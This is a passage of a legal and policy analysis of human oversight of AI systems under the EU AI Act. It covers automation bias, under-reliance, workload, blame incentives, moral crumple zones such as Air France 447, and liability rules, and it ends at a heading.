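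Baum and colleagues raise several difficulties with their own proposal. Written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control, because an organisation can produce both without changing anything the agent does. The regime also takes much time and attention, and a person without support will fail at it even if the technology works. Luck still plays a part, because two equally careful people may write equally sensible agendas and only one agenda may cover the case that arises. Finally, their account of responsibility covers one person supervising one or more agents, but does not yet extend to an institution or to several people who share the task.

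Baum and colleagues assume that the deployer normally writes the agenda, as part of its duties under Article 26, while the provider has to build a system that can take one. But under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's obligations. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. If it could, a careful deployer might, perversely, take on more duties than one that left the default settings alone.

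They also doubt that current agents can do what the proposal requires. Judging by the record of deployed agents, they think people cannot yet express an agenda, check an agent's actions against it and revise it as the proposal intends. If effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on these abilities, they conclude, organisations should postpone deploying it until it supports them. A less drastic step for the research-group lead would be to let the agent draft messages but not send them. She would regain the chance to stop the leak before it happened, but lose much of the time the agent was saving her.

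## Attention and automation bias

Holding the agent's messages for approval helps only if the research-group lead reads them. After forty drafts in an afternoon, she may click "send" out of habit. In that case, she can still stop a message (causal power) and knows which findings are unpublished (epistemic access), but she lacks what Sterz and colleagues call self-control.

Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the task, but it does not require long deliberation. Sterz and colleagues count a worker as self-controlled even if he hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would injure a colleague, though they concede that one could call this an instinctive jolt. They also suggest that the other conditions often depend on self-control. Someone whose mind has wandered does not take in what is on her screen, so an overseer who seems badly informed may not be paying attention.

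### Three reasons for missing a leak

Three operators at a water utility oversee an AI system that controls pipe pressure. The first has watched steady readings for four hours and doesn't notice when one of them drops. The second notices, but the system reports "no leak" and she accepts this without checking the backup gauge. The third doesn't check the gauge either, because the system has been right about this pipe thousands of times and the pipe serves an empty building. All three miss the leak, and the log would look the same for each.

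The first operator has lost vigilance. Gaube and colleagues write that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they struggle to stay vigilant. Her lapse has little to do with trust, since she could deeply distrust the system and still stop paying attention.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that researchers attribute to automation bias. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong output without evaluating it critically. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention, and found that people skip independent checks especially when under mental load.

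The third operator may be relying on the system reasonably. If a benefits system is wrong in one in 500 outputs and a proper check takes six minutes, an officer spends an average of 50 hours checking for every error he finds. That is too long to spend finding a misspelt street name, but perhaps not an error in a family's income. Sterz and colleagues accept that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably. The danger is "learned carelessness", Parasuraman and Manzey's term for what can develop when nothing bad happens for some time. Reliance stays reasonable only if the person would start checking again when the system changed or a case looked unusual.

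### What "remain aware" requires

Under Article 14(4)(b), overseers must be enabled to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. The word "remain" implies that a warning on an overseer's first day is not enough if she later forgets it. Automatic reliance isn't always over-reliance, since a habit of accepting outputs can serve her well for years. Because the text mentions both, she should be aware of the habit even while it does no harm.

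Point (b) concerns reliance "on the output", a phrase that fits commission errors better than omission errors. If a fraud system fails to flag a false claim, it has produced an output only if the absence of a flag counts as one. Counting it seems reasonable for a system that sorts every case into flagged and unflagged, but less so for one that sounds an occasional alarm. Loss of vigilance has to come under point (a), which requires that overseers be able to "duly monitor" the system, because point (b) does not cover it.

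Point (b) concerns whether overseers are aware of automation bias, not whether they overcome it. A recruiter who can define the bias could still approve every ranking. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) sees a considerable risk that providers will treat the point as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could fulfil. The paper rejects this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody has to assess whether the measures made overseers aware.

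They go further and argue that Article 14 demands measures that make the bias less likely. This is convincing as a reading of the whole article, but it fits poorly with point (b), where the legislators wrote only "aware". The duty to reduce the bias is simpler to derive from paragraph 1, which requires effective oversight, because a person who follows every wrong output does not oversee the system effectively, even if she knows about the bias.

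It is not clear why the Act names only automation bias. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already mentioned it. Laux and Ruschemeier found a fuller explanation in a European Parliament opinion, which referred to experiments and warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement. The final recitals do not repeat this explanation. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no rule of EU law before Article 14 that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

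### Who is responsible, and how to prove it

Point (b) binds the provider, but the bias and many of its causes arise at the deployer's premises. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability, workload, task complexity, the social environment and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but not how tired the deployer's staff are. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore consider it plausible that Article 26(2), read together with Article 14, obliges deployers to enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes.

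Proving that automation bias caused a particular error is harder. Suppose a clerk approved a letter that wrongly stopped someone's benefits. He may have trusted the AI system blindly, misread the file, or weighed the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that psychologists need many data points to establish a bias and usually rely on experiments, which would be expensive to stage after the fact. Standardised tests might help one day, but researchers still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behaviour. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records, such as the time stamps of decisions.

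The unbiased decision is also not always clear. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, the provider of a hiring tool treats selection as fair if each group's rate is at least 80% of the highest rate. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which falls short of the threshold, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who lets the result stand may be deferring to the tool, or she may have noticed how small the numbers are. The provider's threshold alone does not show whether her decision was right, because she has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which relies less on statistics.

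These difficulties matter less if an authority does not have to prove bias. If the time stamps show that the clerk approved 300 letters at four seconds each, he cannot have read them, and his oversight was ineffective whether he trusted the system or had a quota to meet. The authority would still need to know the cause to decide whether the provider or the deployer should fix it, but it can examine the screen and the quota without having to establish what the clerk was thinking.

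Article 14 does not apply to some systems in the sensitive areas because they only support a human assessment and so are not classed as high-risk. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems meet this condition. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can turn such support into the real decision. The people most likely to defer to these systems then lack the protection of Article 14(4)(b).

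### Whether awareness reduces the bias

Point (b) is useful only if people who know about the bias are less prone to it. A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 gives some reason to doubt this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians first completed 20 hours of training, which included evaluating AI output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

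The physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

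The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI. The comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its scores, so the 14-point gap may reflect both the harm of wrong advice and the lost benefit of correct advice. Even a physician who ignored the model completely might have scored below the comparison group.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy and avoided this problem because both groups saw the same recommendations. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was deliberately wrong in three cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher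 than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light seems a likelier cause of this improvement than the benchmark figure, so the improvement should not be credited to awareness. The benchmark figure is a general reminder that the model can be wrong, while the traffic light shows the physician which recommendation to doubt. The researchers did not test the two separately. They derived the traffic light from the ratings of three language models from different families, so it would fail to flag an error that all three shared.

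The evidence on general warnings alone is weak. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) gave 52 people short texts with no disclaimer or with one in small print, in bold or in a banner. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, and placement had no significant effect. But texts without a disclaimer averaged 3.12, so the ratings can hardly have measured its influence. Todkar also asked participants how much they trusted the texts, but did not test whether they caught errors. At most, the study is a reason not to assume that a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen works.

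Training people on a system's actual errors is more specific than telling them that errors happen. Sterz and colleagues support it with a 2008 study of diagnostic aids in industrial process control, so the benefit may not carry over to recruiters or doctors using language models. By contrast, in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, as Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists first read ten mammograms on which the supposed AI was always right, to establish its credibility. It was then wrong on 12 of the next 40, and on those 12 accuracy fell from about 80% to below 50% in every experience group. The experiment had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so we can't tell how much the first ten mammograms contributed to the drop.

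Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. This would suit a field in which the evidence changes quickly, because a standard that only prescribed a warning text could be out of date before the high-risk rules apply.

### Workload and rare errors

Rosbach and colleagues tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's predictions. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases the experts abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice from the AI. Under time pressure this was no more common, but the experts relied more on the AI and made larger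 errors. Other research is divided, and some studies have found that people rely less on automation when time is short.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. A provider can make outputs easier to correct and verify, for instance by letting the recruiter correct a score with one click and showing the relevant part of the CV beside it.

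Experiments on automation bias provide little evidence about rare errors, because researchers need enough errors to measure. The advice was wrong in 50% of cases in the two physician trials and in 30% of the later mammograms. If a system errs once in 2,000 outputs and an overseer sees 60 a day, she will see an error about once every 33 working days. The chance that she sees none in a month of 20 working days is (1 − 1/2,000)¹²⁰⁰, or about 55%. She has far more opportunity to become careless than a trial participant, so the trials may understate automation bias.

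Studies may also overstate automation bias, because participants often have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no evidence of it in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while all four that showed no evidence of bias used experts on tasks from their own work.

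A trial with real patients also found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with what the doctors would have written anyway. The comparison also doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

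The evidence supports taking automation bias seriously, but it does not justify applying a laboratory figure to a particular office. Deployers would have to measure how their own overseers perform.

### Rejecting correct outputs

The opposite error is under-reliance, or rejecting correct outputs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists possible causes, including overestimating one's own abilities and distrusting a machine because of its past mistakes. Boredom may also be a cause. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs to feel "needed".

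People's general tendency may even be to give advice too little weight. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI predicts 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's prediction, so she has given it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues report that 0.5 is generally rational for well-intentioned, independent advice, but that people on average move only about 30% of the way. In their own experiment, the AI's prediction had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate, which they interpret as a moderate anchoring effect. But equal weight is sensible if the AI is at least as accurate as the expert. Distinguishing bias from reasonable reliance therefore requires more than an average weight;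 it requires checking whether experts give the AI less weight when it is wrong.

A general warning about automation bias can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that an overseer rejects 20 of these along with 10 correct ones. She has made 40 wrong decisions, by accepting 30 wrong outputs and rejecting 10 correct ones. After a reminder about automation bias, she becomes more suspicious of every output and rejects 30 wrong ones and 60 correct ones. She catches more errors, but now makes 80 wrong decisions. A signal that helped her reject 30 wrong outputs and still 10 correct ones would reduce the total to 30.

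Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14(4)(b) may omit under-reliance because lawmakers chose to prioritise human autonomy, even if this leads to some human errors. They warn that providers may then have an incentive to encourage users to reject AI outputs too often, while the deployer and the people affected bear the consequences. For example, a patient does not benefit from a doctor's autonomy when the doctor dismisses a correct cancer warning.

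The rest of Article 14 gives some protection against overseers distrusting a system too much. Under point (a), they must be able to understand its "capacities and limitations", and someone who understands a system's capacities knows when there is good reason to trust it. Paragraph 2 also covers risks that arise when people use the system, which arguably include the risk of a harmful override. Complying with point (b) simply by making overseers distrust the system would therefore conflict with the rest of the article.

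### Breaks, rotation and the meaning of "support"

Job design can address causes of inattention that awareness does not. The remedy depends on whether the overseer has too much or too little to do. A benefits clerk with 400 cases a day needs fewer cases. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly, so cutting the clerk's caseload will help less if his bonus still depends on speed. A filter that shows him only doubtful cases would also reduce his load, but he would then depend on the filter being right about the rest.

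The water operator with four hours of steady readings needs interruptions. Three operators on an eight-hour shift could take 40-minute turns, so that each watches four times and does other work in between. This requires 11 handovers, and an operator who forgets to mention a slowly falling reading at one of them could cause the failure that rotation is meant to prevent. The right length for a turn depends on the task and has to be tested.

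Sterz and colleagues draw on a model from work psychology in which jobs are more motivating if they offer variety, a recognisable whole task, significance, autonomy and feedback. The EDPS checklist limits variety because it says that operators should do no other tasks while overseeing. Rotation provides variety within that rule if the operator does her other work between oversight turns. Feedback is difficult when errors are rare, because she seldom learns what she missed. The utility could show her examples of past failures or plant test errors if it does so safely.

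Article 26(2) requires deployers to give overseers "the necessary support". The better reading is that this includes working conditions in which the overseer can stay attentive enough for the task, though not any particular schedule of breaks. The deployer controls most of these conditions, and if no ordinary person could stay attentive for the length of a shift, relief is as necessary as a working screen. A narrower reading would limit support to things like technical help and a manager who can be reached. Article 26(3) counts in favour of that reading because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. But that freedom concerns how the deployer implements oversight, and the deployer must still provide whatever support is necessary.

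The provider can make this duty more concrete by stating a maximum monitoring time in the instructions for use, for example if tests show that operators miss more alarms after 40 minutes. The deployer must follow those instructions under Article 26(1), and an authority could compare the limit with the duty roster.

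## Motivation and blame

An overseer who is rested, has clear information and can override the system may still not care whether she prevents harm. This is why Sterz and colleagues made fitting intentions one of their four conditions for effective oversight. A recruiter who lets a doubtful ranking stand because checking it would delay 300 other applicants can still have fitting intentions, since such intentions can take other people's interests into account. If she does so to go home early, she probably lacks them.

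### Why an able overseer may not act

Ill will is the clearest case. The racist admissions officer does more damage the better he knows the system, because he can tell which overrides nobody will notice. Training and explanations therefore increase the damage. The university has to compare his overrides across groups of applicants and remove him from the role if the comparison confirms that he is discriminating.

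An indifferent overseer has nothing against the people affected but doesn't think their problems are worth the effort. From outside, this looks much like a lapse of attention, but it needs a different remedy. Shorter shifts help a clerk who cannot concentrate but do little for one who isn't trying. The two problems can also overlap. Sterz and colleagues suggest that when people become careless because a system is reliable, this could count either as a loss of self-control or as a gradual change towards intentions that no longer fit the job.

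Conflicting roles can produce the same result in someone who is neither prejudiced nor lazy. Suppose the supermarket's recruiter has to fill 20 posts by Friday and also check whether the ranking tool treats older applicants fairly. She suspects it has marked down 30 people over fifty. Interviewing them for 20 minutes each would take ten hours, and her manager measures only how fast she fills posts. Sterz and colleagues describe a sharper conflict, in which an HR manager is supposed to invite only the best candidates but can correct the unfairness only by inviting additional ones who seem less suitable.

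The recruiter's two roles may conflict less than they seem to. If the tool underrates older applicants, some of those who seem less suitable are good candidates, and inviting them serves both roles. But she still needs the ten hours, and telling her to care more about fairness won't free up that time. The chain could count the fairness check towards her targets or give it to a colleague. Such conflicts are likely when the same person operates and oversees the tool, but a separate overseer whose bonus depended on speed would have the same problem.

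Fear of blame may lead even an overseer who sincerely wants to prevent harm to accept an output she believes is wrong. If she overrides it and is mistaken, the mistake is hers, whereas a mistaken acceptance would look like the system's error. Sterz and colleagues expect this where overseers have to file a report after each override and doubt that they could justify the override.

### How penalties shape the choice

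A simple model shows how the fear can affect a decision. A benefits officer can accept or override a proposal to stop a payment. The table gives the penalty he expects from his employer in each case, in arbitrary points that might stand for a reprimand or a poor appraisal.

| | The output was right | The output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He accepts it | 0 | 2 |
| He overrides it | 8 | 0 |

Suppose he thinks the output is 70% likely to be wrong. His expected penalty is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points if he accepts it and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points if he overrides it. If he cares only about protecting himself, he accepts an output he thinks is probably wrong. If his estimate is accurate, about 70 wrong outputs take effect in every 100 such cases.

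More generally, if a wrong acceptance costs him *a* and a wrong override costs him *b*, he overrides only when the probability that the output is wrong exceeds

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

With the penalties in the table, that threshold is 8/10, or 80%. If the agency swaps the penalties, so that he loses 8 points for a wrong acceptance and 2 for a wrong override, the threshold falls to 20%. He will now override an output that is only 30% likely to be wrong, because the expected penalty is 2.4 points for accepting it and 1.4 for overriding it. Over 100 such cases, he changes 70 outputs that were right.

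Whether those overrides are needless depends on how much harm each error does. If paying someone who isn't entitled is about as bad as stopping the income of someone who is, most of the overrides were mistakes. But if the wrongful stop is four times as bad, 20% is the right threshold. Equal penalties for the two errors give a threshold of 50%, which is right only when the errors are equally harmful. An agency that wants its officers to be careful about stopping payments should therefore penalize wrongful stops more heavily than wrongful payments.

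Penalties that are equal on paper can be unequal in practice, because people discover some errors more often than others. When the recruiter wrongly accepts a low ranking, nobody learns how good the applicant was, but when she invites someone ranked 340th and he turns out badly, the whole store knows. Suppose both errors carry a penalty of 5 points, but the chain discovers 10% of wrong acceptances and 80% of wrong overrides. The expected penalties are then 0.5 and 4 points, so overriding a ranking lowers her expected penalty only if she is more than 4/4.5, or about 89%, sure that the ranking is wrong.

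The model leaves out conscience. An overseer with fitting intentions also considers the harm to the claimant, and many people will accept some personal risk to prevent it. But an organisation that relies on this is asking its staff to put themselves at risk to do the right thing.

### Whom people blame

Researchers have tested, mostly in medicine, whether people judge wrong overrides more harshly than wrong acceptances. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and harm followed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They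 included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the recommendation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table regroups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

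| | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor went against the AI |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American adults, nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, standard dose | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults, nonstandard dose | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Grouping by dose matters because a doctor who rejects standard advice departs from both the AI system and normal practice. With the dose held constant, going against the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 0.42 points among Americans for both doses. Among German adults, it lowered the rating by 0.30 points for the standard dose, while the difference for the nonstandard dose was not significant. German physicians judged a nonstandard dose significantly less reasonable if the doctor gave it against the AI's advice than if the AI had recommended it.

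These effects are modest. Every average rating is above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not on the whole condemn the doctor who went against the AI. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, accepting and rejecting the advice received statistically equivalent ratings in all three groups, because the credit for following the AI offset the credit for following normal practice. Tacconelli and colleagues note that they tested a single cancer case and that their physicians all came from academic hospitals. Still, they conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow AI advice that agrees with standard care.

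Studies of radiology have found similar results. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants blamed radiologists more for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said this could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if he had agreed with the AI system, and that telling them how often the system made errors also reduced the blame.

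How a radiologist reviews a scan also seems to affect whether people blame him for a mistake. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* presented a hypothetical malpractice case to 282 participants. Nearly 75% said the radiologist failed in his duty of care when he had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when he had reviewed it twice, although he reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. A second review may well catch errors, but it also protects the radiologist from blame when it catches none. He therefore has a reason to do one for the record even when his time would be better spent elsewhere.

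Doctors worry about liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52% of respondents. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility if an AI system caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

These experiments support one premise of the payoff table, that observers often punish a wrong override more than a wrong acceptance. They do not measure what overseers do when they are afraid of blame. They also used mock trials, whereas a benefits officer is more likely to answer to his manager than to a jury. How much this difference in punishment affects decisions in an office remains an open question.

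### The moral crumple zone

People can also be blamed for harm they could hardly have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the human operator nearest to it.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots had to fly without the aircraft's usual protections against dangerous manoeuvres. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Recovering from a stall requires pushing the nose down.

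The cockpit's design made this harder to work out. Only one pilot could be in control at a time, and neither could feel what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The nose eventually rose so steeply that the computer treated the measurement as invalid and stopped warning of the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurement became valid and the warning sounded again. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

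American headlines focused on the pilots. Some reports mentioned only further down that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and was starting to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish thinks the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover at the start, and she does not claim that they did nothing wrong.

Sterz and colleagues hold that responsibility requires causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. In the first seconds, the pilots arguably had all three. Later, each could cancel the other's actions, the warnings contradicted the correct response, and they were probably panicking, so they were much less responsible for what happened, even though they were still moving the controls. They may deserve blame for the first mistake, but not for the whole four minutes.

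A French court has since gone further than Elish. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge said the lower court, which had acquitted both companies in 2023, had ignored the causal chain within which the pilots acted. Each company was fined €225,000, the maximum. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal, so the judgment is not final. The official investigation had counted pilot error among several causes, which fits shared responsibility better than the court's "solely".

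Elish's cases concern perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and she did not set out to measure how often operators are blamed unfairly. She also gives a counterexample in which the press blamed the computer, after a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish infers that crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. In the days after an Uber test car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, investigators reported preliminary findings that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that automatic braking was switched off.

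Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to particular people, so there is always someone who can be blamed. Suppose a benefits clerk with 400 cases a day approves a letter that wrongly stops a family's income. The agency suspends him and tells the newspapers that a trained officer reviewed the decision. He had a working override, but in the 67 seconds available for each file he could not have known the letter was wrong. Under the formula, he was not responsible for it. The responsible person was the manager who set the quota, knew how long a check takes and could have hired more staff. The clerk would have been responsible if he had had only 20 cases and had not opened the files.

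A nominal overseer can be useful to the organisation without ever catching an error. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title, modelled on "greenwashing", to describe language about humans "in the loop" that makes a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. The paper quotes Green's warning that oversight policies allow agencies to "shirk accountability" for harm.

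### Who is liable in law

The AI Act focuses on providers and deployers, not on the overseer's motives. This makes sense if liability should follow control, because those organisations decide on the interface, staffing and quotas. But the Act does not regulate how an employer treats its staff after a mistake, so a deployer could pay a fine for inadequate oversight and still dismiss the overseer. The Act protects overseers only indirectly, to the extent that the "authority" that Article 26(2) requires includes freedom from sanctions for overriding the system.

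Liability law governs compensation for victims. The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. Bauer (2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*) notes that the directive also provides for the disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link, for example where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

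The directive's most relevant rule for moral crumple zones is that a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party's mistake contributed to the harm. If a defective surgical robot injures a patient, its maker cannot reduce the patient's compensation because the overseer pressed the stop button too late, although it may seek a contribution from others under national law. The directive is much less useful in the benefits office or the supermarket, because it covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss alone.

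The proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to deal with some of the problems of proof in fault-based claims. The Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer sees no successor. Wilson and colleagues point out that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave organisations a reason to claim that a human was in the loop without saying what that person did. The withdrawal removed that incentive, but it also left people without the easier proof that the directive would have offered for other systems.

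### Bauer's model of contractual penalties

Bauer approaches the problem through contracts. A client who buys an AI-supported service cannot see whether the provider keeps staff who can step in when the AI fails. The provider can make its claim to have such staff credible by promising to pay if the service fails. This promise is evidence of capable staff if a provider without them could not afford to make it. The "penalty" in the paper is this contractual payment, not a fine under the AI Act.

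The promise has to exceed the client's loss, because a client cannot prove every failure. If she can prove 85% of failures, she needs 1/0.85, or about 1.18 times her loss, to be fully compensated on average. Proof becomes harder if the tool that checks the work is built on the same AI model as the tool that produced it, since both may make the same mistake. In Bauer's notation, the smallest sufficient multiple is

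1 / (θ₀(1 − ξκ))

where θ₀ is the basic probability of proving a failure and ξκ is the reduction caused by shared errors. With θ₀ at 0.85 and ξκ at 0.3, the multiple rises to about 1.68.

Courts may refuse to enforce a payment above the actual loss. English courts enforce it unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that a court could recognise human fallback capability as such an interest, but only if contracts of this kind distinguish good providers from bad ones. The contracts do that only if people expect courts to enforce them, so an expectation of enforcement or of non-enforcement can sustain itself. In his calibration for England, the market settles at a payment of 4 times the loss if the expected multiple is above 1.77, and at plain compensation if it is below. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, providers can no longer back large promises,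 and expectations can fall below 1.77 and stay there even after the insurance returns.

The model is useful for showing how a temporary insurance problem could lastingly weaken the incentive to keep capable staff, but it is not evidence that this happens. Bauer calibrated the main numbers from legal sources rather than estimating them from market data, and he knows of no court that has accepted the central premise. A computer has verified that some of the results follow from the assumptions, but this does not show that the assumptions are true. Bauer also discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy. His claim that a provider can certify oversight "only" through such a promise seems too strong, since an independent body could test overseers on cases with known answers.

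The model also does not cover how a provider facing large payments would treat its staff. The provider might hire more overseers, or it might discipline overseers for every override that leads to a claim, which would bring back the problem in the payoff table.

### Holding the overseer to account

The argument for holding overseers personally accountable is that people take more care when they expect to have to explain themselves. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who feels accountable will try harder to understand the case and stay attentive to it. This is most plausible for an indifferent overseer, whose indifference nothing else in the Act addresses. But feeling accountable can also cause stress and make her avoid decisions she would find hard to defend. Sterz and colleagues present these effects partly as hypotheses, so it would be rash to claim that accountability helps or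 harms on balance.

If the agency penalizes the benefits officer for outcomes, it shifts the threshold at which he overrides. It can instead hold him accountable for whether he examined the case. Suppose that opening a file takes one point of effort, that the agency audits half of his decisions, and that he loses three points for any audited decision he made without opening the file. He then loses 1.5 points on average by leaving a file closed, which is more than the effort of opening it. The penalty is the same whether he accepted or overrode the output, so it gives him no reason to prefer either. He could still open the file without reading it, so the auditor would have to ask him what he found.

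This rule would not penalize an honest mistake made after a proper check, but it would still penalize ill will and persistent neglect. It is fair only if he has time to open the files. With 400 cases a day he cannot comply, and the audit would blame him for something he cannot control. He should at least be able to report this in writing. If his manager reads the report and keeps the quota, she is responsible for the next wrong letter because she knows about the risk and has the power to reduce it.

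## Whether the law judges design or outcomes

Suppose the benefits agency cuts the clerk's caseload to 20 files a day, and an audit confirms that he reads every one. He still approves most of the incorrect letters. Nobody is obviously neglecting a duty, yet the oversight isn't working. Whether this breaches the AI Act depends on whether Article 14 is about how well people are equipped to oversee a system or how well they oversee it.

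### Three readings

The requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system could set three different standards. For the supermarket's ranking tool they would work like this:

- On the design reading, the provider complies if the system and the arrangements around it equip a person to oversee it. An inspector would look at the screen, the override and the instructions for use, and judge whether a recruiter has what she needs.
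- On the capability reading, the provider complies if representative overseers succeed in tests. Somebody might give 30 ordinary recruiters a set of applications with known errors and count how many they correct.
- On the outcome reading, compliance depends on whether oversight reduces harm in actual use. The inspector would go to the supermarket and find out how many applicants the tool misjudged and how many of them the recruiter rescued.

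The design reading relies on predicting how people will behave, and those predictions can be wrong. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. An inspector using the design reading would probably have counted that explanation in the system's favour. The piece gives no figures, but the finding is consistent with the trials in which trained physicians followed a language model's mistakes.

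Success in a test doesn't guarantee success at work either. A recruiter in a test is rested, knows that someone is watching, and comes across errors often enough to stay alert. At work she may have none of these advantages.

### What the wording supports

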